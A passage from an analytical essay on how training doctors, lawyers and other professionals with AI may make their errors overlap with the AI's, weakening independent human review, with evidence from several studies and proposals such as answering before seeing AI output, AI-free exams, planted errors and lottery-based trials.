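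| Society | 31 / 15 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 |

The correlation between people's biases and the models' biases was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards, the opposite of what we would expect if people were absorbing the models' biases. Spiro concludes that the models inherited biases people already had.

Five categories are very few. Without the technology category, the correlation before ChatGPT drops to about 0.55, and the change between the two periods could easily be chance. People and models can also have the same average bias in a category while being wrong on different questions. But it is hard to doubt that models pick up some human mistakes, since they learn from human writing, so the independent baseline was never perfectly independent of these systems. The effect of training experts with AI is the overlap in errors it adds to what was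 already there.

### Judging separately and breaking ties

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on how much overlap there was. It tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

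Berger and colleagues applied this procedure to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

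The tree is more accurate on average because the AI is usually right and the tree makes better use of its correct answers. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who had seen the AI's advice changed their minds only 34% of the time. Showing people the advice worked better when the AI was wrong. People who already had the right answer kept it 80% of the time, but the tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. An organisation that cares about average accuracy should probably prefer the tree, but one that mainly fears the AI's rare mistakes has reason to hesitate.

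Those tiebreaker figures also show that people and the AI made some of the same errors. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, we would expect tiebreakers to do at least as well when the AI was wrong, because the first person had got those cases right. Instead, they were right 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and 71% when it was right. Averaged over the ten datasets, the AI was wrong on about 23% of cases, one unaided person was wrong on about 31%, and both were wrong on about 10%. That gives a ρ of roughly 0.15, which is crude because the tasks were so different, and most of these AI systems were not language models. Still, it shows some overlap between the AI's errors and those of people whose training mostly predates ChatGPT.

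Suppose AI training raised that ρ to 0.35 without changing anyone's error rate. The person and the AI would both be wrong on 14% of cases. In yes-or-no tasks they would give the same wrong answer, so nobody would look further. Disagreements would fall from about 34% of cases to 26%. A hospital that used the tree would pay for fewer tiebreaks and might well think its reviewers had improved.

The tree also depends on people who can do the task alone. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people working unaided were right only 51% of the time, and the tree did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations. Having people judge without the AI doesn't help much if they never learned the skill.

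For now, many clinicians do have it. Zöller, Berger and colleagues simulated teams of doctors and AI models using more than 40,000 diagnoses. According to Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of AI models beat 85% of the individual doctors, but when the AI failed, people often knew the right diagnosis. Mixed teams did best, and a cohort with more AI-like errors would put that benefit at risk.

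### Feeling sure of a wrong answer

A reviewer who shares few of the AI's errors can still defer to it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

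In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% correctly when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. When they asked it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

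People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't detectably fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

This may look like the reverse of Berger and colleagues' finding, that 80% of people kept their answers against wrong advice, because the two figures count different people. Berger and colleagues counted only people who already had the right answer, while Shaw and Nave counted everyone who asked the chatbot, many of whom would have got the puzzle wrong alone. The tasks differed too, but the most likely lesson is that having a good answer of one's own makes it easier to reject a bad one. Someone who has always seen the AI's answer first would have a good answer of their own less often.

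Payment and feedback helped people reject wrong advice, but only partly. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. Those people rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot (64.2% against 42.4%). Much of the gain may therefore have come from trying harder rather than from learning when to distrust the AI.

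The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes research in which adding a person improved a team of machines even when the machines were better on average. This worked if people and machines made different mistakes and if both were more confident when they were more likely to be right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were still right more often when they felt surer. But they were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice, so no one could have used their confidence to decide which advice to check.

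### Textbooks also taught everyone the same mistakes

One argument against worrying about an AI-trained cohort is that experts have always learned from shared sources. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that people's judgments are rarely independent, because they watch the same news, browse the same websites and have the same cognitive biases. Two cardiologists who studied the same textbook would share its mistakes, yet hospitals have still found second opinions useful.

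But no hospital asked those cardiologists to check the textbook. Its mistakes weakened the second opinion by making the cardiologists more like each other. They didn't make them more like a machine that reads electrocardiograms, so either cardiologist could still notice the machine's own faults. When people learn from the same kind of AI that they later review, any mistakes they pick up from it are ones they are supposed to catch.

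A textbook also leaves more of the thinking to its readers than an AI does. An AI can tell two students whether a breathless patient has the signs of heart failure. A textbook might describe those signs, but the students still have to judge the patient themselves, and they may make different mistakes.

The objection is partly right about language models, because they learned from textbooks too. A model and a textbook-trained doctor probably share some textbook errors. AI teaching can only add errors that the model makes and the doctor wouldn't otherwise make, so it would add few if nearly all of the model's errors came from human writing. But the data from Berger and colleagues suggest that it could add many, because a single unaided person was right on more than half of the cases that the AI got wrong (roughly 13 of every 23).

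### Knowing how the AI fails

People who grew up with AI may know its weaknesses better than their elders do. Someone who has used it for ten years might check every count and reference by habit. If these reviewers look hardest where the AI is most likely to be wrong, their ρ could be lower than that of people who trained without AI, and the weaker claim would be false for those kinds of error.

Spiro's table offers weak evidence that they could. Before ChatGPT, forecasters overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 points, almost exactly as much as the models did. Afterwards they underestimated it by 8. Spiro suggests that forecasters who knew technology well may have noticed the models' overconfidence and corrected for it. The later period had only eight questions, so the change may also be noise. In the Boston Consulting Group trial, by contrast, using GPT-4 made consultants more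 optimistic about questions it couldn't answer. But they used it for three hours at most, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of ten years' use.

Experience should help most with failures that a person can recognise from the question, such as miscounting the objects in a photograph. It should help less when a patient's rare disease looks like a common one, because the case gives no obvious warning sign.

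What people learn about one model may also be wrong for the next. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, ranks models on 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max, a model from another company, on judging colours. A reviewer who had learned to trust Qwen-3.8-Max on colours could be misled after their employer switched to GPT-6 Astra.

### When checking is easier than producing

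Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could work out by hand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 does. It doesn't matter how they learned arithmetic or whether they could have found the factors themselves. For work like this, never-skilling does little harm to a reviewer.

A reviewer can look up each condition on an AI-written list of diagnoses, but noticing that a condition is missing takes the same skill as producing the list.

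The essay *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment* argues that rereading the AI's work is enough when confirming a suggestion takes few steps, little expertise and little working memory. When those demands are high, it argues, rereading keeps the reviewer following the AI's reasoning, so the reviewer needs their own estimate to compare with the AI's. The essay draws on a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who consider these three demands.

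A single piece of work can require both kinds of check. A junior lawyer can quickly confirm that a court case cited in an AI's memo exists and contains the quoted passage. Finding out whether a more recent case overturned it takes a further search, and recognizing that the whole memo answers the wrong question takes legal judgment. Checking work is often easier than producing it, but the easy checks tend to be ones that the AI or an ordinary program can also do.

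### Outcomes that nobody's training can change

Some evidence is independent of the AI, regardless of how the reviewer was trained. A biopsy result doesn't depend on what the doctor believes, nor does a bridge's ability to carry its load depend on what the engineer believes. An AI-trained doctor who learns the outcome can discover a mistake that the AI, the supervisor and the whole cohort share.

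People mostly check outcomes when they have doubts. If a reviewer and an AI both think a scan shows nothing, nobody orders a biopsy, so their shared errors are the least likely to be found, at least until the patient gets worse. The hospital's records can look excellent because most cases with known outcomes are ones where somebody was already suspicious.

Following up a random sample of the cases on which the reviewer and the AI agree avoids this problem. In the earlier hospital example, the reviewer with a ρ of 0.3 agreed with the AI on about 9,000 of 10,000 cases, and both were wrong on 246. If the hospital followed up 300 of the agreed cases at random, it would expect to find about eight errors. That is enough to show that the reviewer and the AI share some errors, but not enough to say exactly what kinds. A biopsy of a healthy person does harm, so the hospital might have to use a repeat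 scan some months later instead.

Experiments go further, because the experimenter can choose a test whose result would differ if a belief were wrong. A chemist who has learned from an AI that a reaction works can try it. But someone first has to think the belief is worth testing, and if the whole cohort is equally sure of it, perhaps nobody will.

### What people can see for themselves

People can also check an AI's answers against what is in front of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people but resemble ones that at least one model had failed. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when each had to answer four closely related questions correctly on every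 repeated try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

Someone trained entirely by an AI can still count mugs. The weaker claim probably fails on questions like this, because people learn to see and count long before they learn a profession. But Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models tend to get wrong, so these results don't show how often reviewers would catch a mistake by eye in ordinary work.

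A second AI would often be a poor substitute for an independent human reviewer. In *HumanSightBench*, before GPT-6 Astra was added, none of the eight models solved the same 461 of 2,876 questions in any of three attempts. Counting had the highest share of unsolved questions, at 61.8%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models into eleven causes. On tasks where at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason, such as missing a decisive visual clue.

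People aren't always better than AI at seeing. *FlowBench* (2026) tested spatial judgments, including how objects would relate after a movement. On questions about whether anything was near an object, or how many things were, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The comparison is rough because they answered different sets of questions. People also did worse when the movement changed the answer (68.5%) than when it didn't (84%). On one type of question, every error they made was to give the answer that had been right before the movement.

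Anyone can see a radiology scan, but radiologists need years to learn which grey patch is a tumour. If an AI has pointed out the patches throughout those years, it has also trained the radiologist's perception. Even simple perceptual judgments can shift when they are ambiguous, as they did in the experiments with sad and happy faces.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the most complete substitute for a human reviewer. An author can write a proof in a language called Lean, in enough detail for a small program to confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. The program applies fixed logical rules, not anything learned from an AI. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines,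 far more than anyone could check by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Confirming that the steps of such a proof are valid doesn't depend on whether a reviewer thinks like an AI.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone leaves a condition out of a definition, Lean can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. An AI-trained mathematician could share the misunderstanding that produced the definition. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and several people can read them separately.

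Software can get some of the same benefit. A program can prove that code meets a written specification, or run thousands of tests on it, but it can't determine whether the specification is right. A hospital's booking system might pass every test and still have no way to record that a patient needs an interpreter, because nobody thought to include that in the specification.

### Where people have little else to compare with

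Fields differ greatly in how much of this outside evidence they have.

| Field | Outside evidence | Usual wait | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computer-checked proofs | Short | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Programming | Tests and crashes | Seconds to months | Needs that nobody wrote down |
| Radiology | Biopsies and later scans | Days to years | Cases that nobody follows up |
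| Patent drafting | Court rulings | Many years, if ever | Most of the wording |
| History | Newly found documents | Unpredictable | Most explanations of why things happened |
| Criminal sentencing | Rearrests | Years | What people in prison would have done if free |

An independent baseline would be hardest to replace in the last three rows. A patent lawyer can't run an experiment to find out how a judge will read a claim, and a historian can't rerun a war. They mostly check an AI's answer against what other people in their field think. If those people learned from the same AI, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it used to be.

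Sentencing errors are harder to catch than they seem, because the decision itself can hide the outcome. The rearrest data that Berger and colleagues used cover the three years after release, and even there the AI was right in only 67% of cases. Someone still in prison has no such record. If an AI and a judge both wrongly think a person is dangerous, and the judge keeps that person locked up, neither the court nor anyone who later trains on its files will find out that they were wrong.

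## Ways to keep some training and some trainees independent of AI

Schools and employers can protect trainees' unaided skill with fairly simple measures, such as having them answer before the AI does and testing them without it. Keeping trainees' mistakes different from the AI's is harder, and nobody has yet shown that any of these measures achieves this. Most of the people who can now judge a patent or a prison sentence without AI learned to do so before 2022, and they will retire. To replace them, some schools would have to train at least a few people with little or no AI. The schools would learn most by starting soon, while they can still compare these trainees with older professionals.

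### Answering before the AI does

The cheapest measure is to change the software so that it shows the AI's answer only after trainees have typed their own and said how sure they are. A BMJ article recommends this order for junior doctors, who would then use the AI to challenge or widen their own list of possible diagnoses. Writing the list first makes trainees think of a range of causes themselves, which is useful practice for symptoms like chest pain. Of the 42.6 million US emergency visits for chest pain that the article cites, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart), and more than half had causes outside the heart.

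Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people an AI whose advice was sometimes wrong. People followed the wrong advice less often when the software made them decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when it just showed the advice with an explanation. They also liked those versions least, so trainees may look for ways around them, such as typing a random answer to unlock the AI's.

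People in the experiments with sad and happy faces drifted towards the AI's bias even in their first answers, so answering first doesn't fully protect independence. But it would let a hospital detect the drift, because each first answer is close to an unaided judgment. Every year, the hospital could estimate ρ, the correlation between a trainee's errors and the AI's, and see whether it was rising.

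The main drawback is time. If a first answer takes three minutes, a trainee who sees 20 patients a day spends an hour on it. A hospital that can't spare the hour could lock the AI's answer on a random one in five cases and still get useful information.

### AI-free stages and flying by hand

Trainees can only answer before consulting AI if they have the skill to do so, which is the argument for keeping AI out of early training. MIT (2026), a report on AI in teaching by a committee of staff and students, similarly distinguishes between first-year students still building basic skills and doctoral students who use AI to search the literature of a field they know well.

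New York City has introduced one of the largest restrictions so far. Its public schools have paused the use of generative AI by nearly 600,000 pupils for the 2026–27 school year (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The pause covers classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. One of the concerns in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* is that these tools make it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do themselves. Exemptions include assistive technology for pupils with disabilities and tools for multilingual learners (Hidalgo, *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, 2026). Los Angeles has also restricted student use (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, 2026).

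Researchers will probably learn little about AI-free training from New York's pause, because it lasts one year, covers every pupil in those grades, and can't stop anyone from using ChatGPT at home. They could learn more from the high schools, where Hidalgo reports that the city is trying out five approved tools with at most 50,000 students, roughly one in six. If the city chose the classes by lottery and tested everyone without AI at the end of the year, it would have one of the largest trials of AI in education at little extra cost.

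Nobody has tested an AI-free stage that lasted for years, and the short-term evidence is mixed. In the tissue-diagnosis experiments, people who first practised without AI still copied its mistakes later. But patent lawyers with years of practice without AI got better at unaided reviewing after using it for three months. An AI-free start probably helps people form a skill, but they may still stop using that skill once they have the tool.

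Airlines have dealt with that second problem for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis of flight data found more errors in manual handling. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise flying departures and arrivals by hand in a simulator.

A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests what such practice should include. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation the pilots could use. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely did it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the moving map and recognising that an instrument had failed. A reviewer's job consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these. A doctor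 who occasionally writes up a simple case unaided may therefore be practising skills that were unlikely to fade.

The aviation precedent also differs from reviewing because a pilot usually knows when the autopilot has switched off, while a reviewer has to notice that a system is wrong when it appears to be working normally. *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters* (Verdonk, 2026) applies the precedent mainly to doctors who may lose AI altogether, in remote clinics, disasters or military operations. It proposes regular exercises without AI and a defined level of unaided skill. A required level seems better than a fixed number of AI-free months, because trainees learn at different speeds and the school finds out whether the AI-free stage has worked.

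### Exams that keep AI out

Without unaided exams, a school can't tell whether its other measures are working. Fan describes a study in which Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do. Their results rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. A school that looked only at the unsupervised work would have concluded that its students were learning more.

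Some professions have already tightened their exams. In December 2025 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which qualifies accountants in many countries, announced that it would stop offering most of its exams remotely from March 2026, partly because AI had made cheating harder to prevent. Chess players have long trained with computers but competed without them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. However, a player training against a chess computer still has to choose every move, whereas a chatbot can do the student's work.

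Exams also have drawbacks. MIT's committee warns that if instructors put too much weight on in-class exams, students have less reason to work through the long problem sets and projects that build mastery. Timed exams also leave little room for slow, careful thought, which is a good part of what a reviewer does. The committee prefers oral exams, portfolios built up over a semester, and take-home work followed by a conversation about it. These need more teaching assistants and perhaps smaller classes. The committee also recommends against relying on software meant to detect AI writing, which can wrongly flag the work of students who aren't native English speakers.

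The committee doesn't want a single rule for the whole university. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) repeats its advice that every class should post a clear policy and explain the reasons for it. The committee also suggests "AI Light" and "AI Heavy" versions of courses. These could help provide an independent baseline, because the two groups of students would be the same age and at the same university. But if students chose their own version, any difference between the groups might have existed before the course began.

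### What competitive programmers can tell us

The same selection problem affects the largest study of AI-free tests. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Song Yao followed 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Nobody supervises Codeforces contests. The site had no rule against using AI in them until September 2024, and it doesn't enforce the one it has now. Yao matched some of these people to the finalists of two contests that keep AI out, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Entrants to both must pass qualifying rounds without AI before reaching a supervised final.

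Yao could not see who used AI, so inferred it from practice records. Someone who submits AI-written code will tend to be right the first time, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into one score.

Among the 5,283 people in the main analysis who were not finalists, those with a score one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a small difference compared with the average gain of about 300. Among the 1,407 finalists, the score had no detectable link to the gain. The table splits both groups by when people entered their first rated contest. It shows the difference in rating points associated with each one-unit rise in the score (a standard deviation is about 1.5 units), with 95% margins of error.

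| First rated contest | Not finalists | Finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | −4 ± 7 | −3 ± 11 |
| 2019 to mid-2021 | −11 ± 6 | 0 ± 10 |
| Mid-2021 to 2024 | −23 ± 12 | +14 ± 34 |

The loss is largest among people who started after AI coding tools appeared, as we would expect if AI caused it. Among the ICPC finalists in this group, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice even did slightly better. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with their teams' average of 4.8. This result is based on only 67 people.

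The study can't show that people can safely practise with AI as long as they have to pass a test without it, because the test also decides who is in the group studied. Suppose practising with AI harms 60 of every 100 programmers and helps the other 40, and only those it helped can qualify. A study of the qualifiers would find that AI helps, even though it harmed most who tried it and the test improved nobody. Yao accepts that such a test may only reveal skill that people already have. The finalists may also have had coaches and teammates, who could have protected them whether or not the test had any effect.

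The contrast between the two groups is also fragile. The analysis excluded 43% of finalists and 34% of others because they had practised too little after ChatGPT's release. When Yao relaxed that activity requirement as far as possible, finalists with higher scores also gained less. It is also uncertain whether the score measures AI use. People who started shortly before the AI tools appeared were right first time about as often as people who started after, when compared at the same stage of their careers. The difference between the newest and oldest groups was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have helped least.

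An employer can still use an AI-free test to pick out people with unaided skill, however they got it. A school could test whether such an exam also changes how people practise. It would tell randomly chosen classes at the start of the year that the final exam will be AI-free, tell the rest only near the end, and give everyone the same exam. The late announcement would be unfair if the exam counted towards students' grades, so it should not count.

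### Planting errors for reviewers to find

An unaided exam shows whether people can do the work, but reviewers also need to find faults in work that looks finished. A good AI makes few mistakes, so reviewers get little practice at finding them. Airport screeners have a similar problem because weapons in luggage are rare. Their X-ray software can insert images of fictional weapons and then show screeners whether they caught the fakes.

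People are more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search cluttered pictures for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more of them once they were rare again. This is encouraging for training reviewers, although finding an object in a picture is much simpler than noticing that a legal memo answers the wrong question.

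Suppose an AI is wrong on 0.5% of cases and a trainee reviews 200 cases a week. The trainee will see about one real error a week and may never learn that it was an error. If the hospital plants four more errors each week, it will have 20 with known answers after five weeks. A trainee who catches 18 of them probably has a true catch rate between 70% and 97%, and one who catches ten probably has a rate between 30% and 70%. So it takes about a month of ordinary work to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

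The software has to remove each planted error before anyone acts on it, or the exercise could harm a patient. The errors should be copies of mistakes the AI has made, because if a teacher invents them, trainees may learn to recognise the teacher's style. A hospital can only copy mistakes that somebody has noticed, so the mistakes that the AI shares with all its reviewers will be missing unless the hospital finds them through biopsies or other outcomes.

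### Asking people to explain

Supervisors can also talk with a trainee about how they reached an answer and look for problems. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, Brian Gin and Christy Boscardin proposed a structure for these conversations, called DEFT-AI, in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2025. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation for using AI.

If a trainee says that the AI suggested a clot in the lung, the supervisor might first ask what the trainee thought before consulting the AI and what they typed into it. The supervisor then asks what evidence there is for the clot and for the tool's reliability with patients like this one. The trainee assesses their own reasoning, and the supervisor gives feedback and teaches whatever was missing. Finally, they agree how the trainee should use AI next time, which might mean not consulting it until the trainee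 has written their own list of possible diagnoses.

DEFT-AI is a teaching proposal, published without a trial of whether trainees taught this way catch more errors. The method seems likely to help with never-skilling, since a supervisor will soon notice a trainee who can't explain an answer. It is less likely to help with mis-skilling if the supervisor has learned the same mistake from the same AI. It also takes several minutes of a senior's time per case, and AI has given seniors a reason to spend less time with juniors.

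Theoretical computer scientists are now trying something similar on a large scale. STOC, one of the field's main conferences, requires each 2027 submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

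STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so watching every video once would take between 555 and 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which keeps the workload manageable but makes the videos a weaker check. An author could also rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, since nobody asks questions during a recording. An oral exam guards against this better because the examiner can change a condition in the problem and ask what happens.

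Neither method measures independence. Someone who has learned an AI's misconception thoroughly may explain it very well.

### Teachers, cases and outcomes from outside the AI

Lowering ρ requires giving trainees information that doesn't come from the AI. Schools can draw practice cases from hospital or court records instead of having a model write them, and use textbooks and exam papers from before 2022 in subjects that haven't changed much since. They can also hire teachers who trained without AI, including recently retired practitioners.

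This takes more work than it sounds, because staff have to remove patients' names from real cases and find out how each case ended. Old cases also contain the mistakes of their time, but these are at least partly different from the AI's mistakes, and that difference is what matters for a second check. A school with several AI tools could also give different groups of students different tools, though the models' shared tendencies suggest that this would add less variety than hiring different teachers.

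Trainees often miss the outcomes of their own cases because they move to another ward before the result arrives. A hospital could send each trainee a monthly list of their first diagnoses, how sure they were, and each patient's final diagnosis. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback every day. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when US forecasters gave a certain chance of rain, it rained about that often. Patent lawyers can't learn this way when a court ruling takes ten years.

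### Rules that require competence

The law gives employers little reason to pay for any of this. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, the systems must be designed so that these people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Someone who learned the whole field from the system they oversee could meet these requirements.

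The Act comes closest to requiring independence in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. Separate checks may keep one person from copying the other, but both could have learned to compare faces from the same software.

A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring employers to report what share of the AI's known errors their reviewers catch when they judge the cases without its help. This would reward employers for hiring people whose mistakes differ from the AI's, without dictating how those people are trained or how employers find them.

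### The comparison group is disappearing

To find out which measures work, researchers need people who don't use AI, and such people are getting harder to recruit. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it tried to update a well-known study from early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI.

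A growing share of developers declined to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

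The raw results had shifted in AI's favour. Developers who had been in the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took 4% less. But the developers and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing, so METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger. METR did run the experiment and believes that the missing developers and tasks are a minority, so The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* overstated the problem when it reported that METR couldn't repeat the study because developers refused to participate. Still, nobody can say how much the missing developers and tasks would have changed the result.

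Other people agree to work without AI and then use it anyway, as up to a third did in the pilots for the Trio experiment. If 30% of a comparison group do this, and AI affects them as it affects everyone else, the measured difference shrinks to 70% of its true size. Researchers need about twice as many participants to detect the smaller difference (1/0.7² is roughly 2). A larger sample can make up for this dilution but not for the absence of people who don't volunteer.

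METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Both might work for studying productivity. A study of training has to keep people away from AI for months or years, so researchers would do better to recruit them before they start, when they haven't yet built their working habits around it.

### Testing people on cases the AI gets wrong

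A medical school that can still recruit both doctors who trained with AI and doctors who trained without it could compare the two groups directly. Researchers would collect cases that the AI gets wrong and whose correct answers are known from another source, such as a biopsy. They would run the AI several times on each case to make sure that the error was stable. Doctors from both groups would then judge these cases unaided, mixed with others that the AI gets right so that nobody could do well by suspecting everything. The researchers would mainly measure how often each group gives the same wrong answer as the AI.

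In an invented example, 40% of judgments by the AI-trained group repeat the AI's error, compared with 25% in the group that trained without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many judgments:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

With 0.40 and 0.25, this gives 149, or about 150 independent judgments per group.

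Few schools could recruit 150 people per group to judge one case each. If each person judges several cases, the study needs fewer people but more judgments, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. For m cases per person and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, each group needs 149 × (1 + (m−1) × 0.1) judgments. This is the same correction that reduced ten similar reviewers to a few effective ones.

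| Cases per person | People per group | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | 29 | 290 |
| 20 | 22 | 440 |
| 50 | 18 | 900 |

Giving each doctor more than 20 cases barely reduces the number of doctors needed, and tired doctors may make different mistakes from fresh ones. Using very few cases would also be risky, because in a test with only ten cases in total, one widespread misconception could produce most of the gap.

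A 15-point gap could mean that the AI-trained group had learned the AI's errors, or that it was worse at hard cases in general. To tell these apart, the test should include equally hard cases that the AI gets right. If the AI-trained group is worse on those too, the likely problem is never-skilling. If it falls behind only where the AI is wrong, mis-skilling is more likely. Researchers could also add cases misjudged by an AI that the trainees have never used.

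Age is harder to control for, because doctors who trained without AI are mostly older and have seen more patients. Researchers could test people at the same number of years after qualifying, but those tests would take place in different years. They could also compare schools that adopted AI at different times, if the schools were otherwise similar. Only randomly assigning new trainees to learn with or without AI would solve the problem.

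The cheapest useful study to start now may be in breast screening, which already has much of what such a comparison needs. People who read mammograms for the UK's national programme regularly take a test called PERFORMS, made up of sets of 60 difficult cases with known outcomes. In 2023 Yan Chen and colleagues gave two of these sets to a commercial AI and compared its accuracy with that of 552 human readers. The same kind of data could show which cancers the AI and each reader both missed. If the organisers repeated this every few years, they could see whether newer readers were increasingly missing the same cancers as the AI.

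### Who should go without

Withholding a useful tool puts trainees at a disadvantage. In a survey at MIT, more than two-thirds of the students who responded expected AI to be important in their careers, but only a quarter felt the university was preparing them to use it. Trainees without AI would also miss good AI tutoring. Patients could be worse off too, since doctors with AI found adenomas in more people than doctors without it in the colonoscopy trials.

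A hospital can avoid most of the harm to patients by running the AI on every case and showing its findings only to the supervisor. The trainee would still work without the AI's help, and the supervisor could step in if the AI had spotted something. The supervisor would have to check the AI's corrections before passing them on, or the trainee would learn the AI's mistakes.

Only a few people would need to train this way, because one such reviewer could show a whole department which mistakes it shares with its AI. In the earlier hospital example, the AI and a reviewer with a ρ of 0.3 were both wrong on 246 of 10,000 cases. If the hospital sent a random 1,000 of the 10,000 cases to someone whose errors were independent of both, that person would see about 25 of the shared errors, catch about 22 of them, and raise about 100 false alarms.

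Asking for volunteers to train without AI would repeat METR's problem, because people who are happy to give up AI differ from people who aren't. A lottery gives a better comparison. It is also reasonably fair as long as nobody knows which kind of training is better, if trainees know about the lottery before they enrol and can leave. The school could offer the AI-free group extra pay and a course in using AI at the end, and it should stop the trial if either group falls clearly behind. A single hospital has little reason to pay for this when a rival can hire the doctor afterwards, so the money would probably have to come from a government or a professional body.

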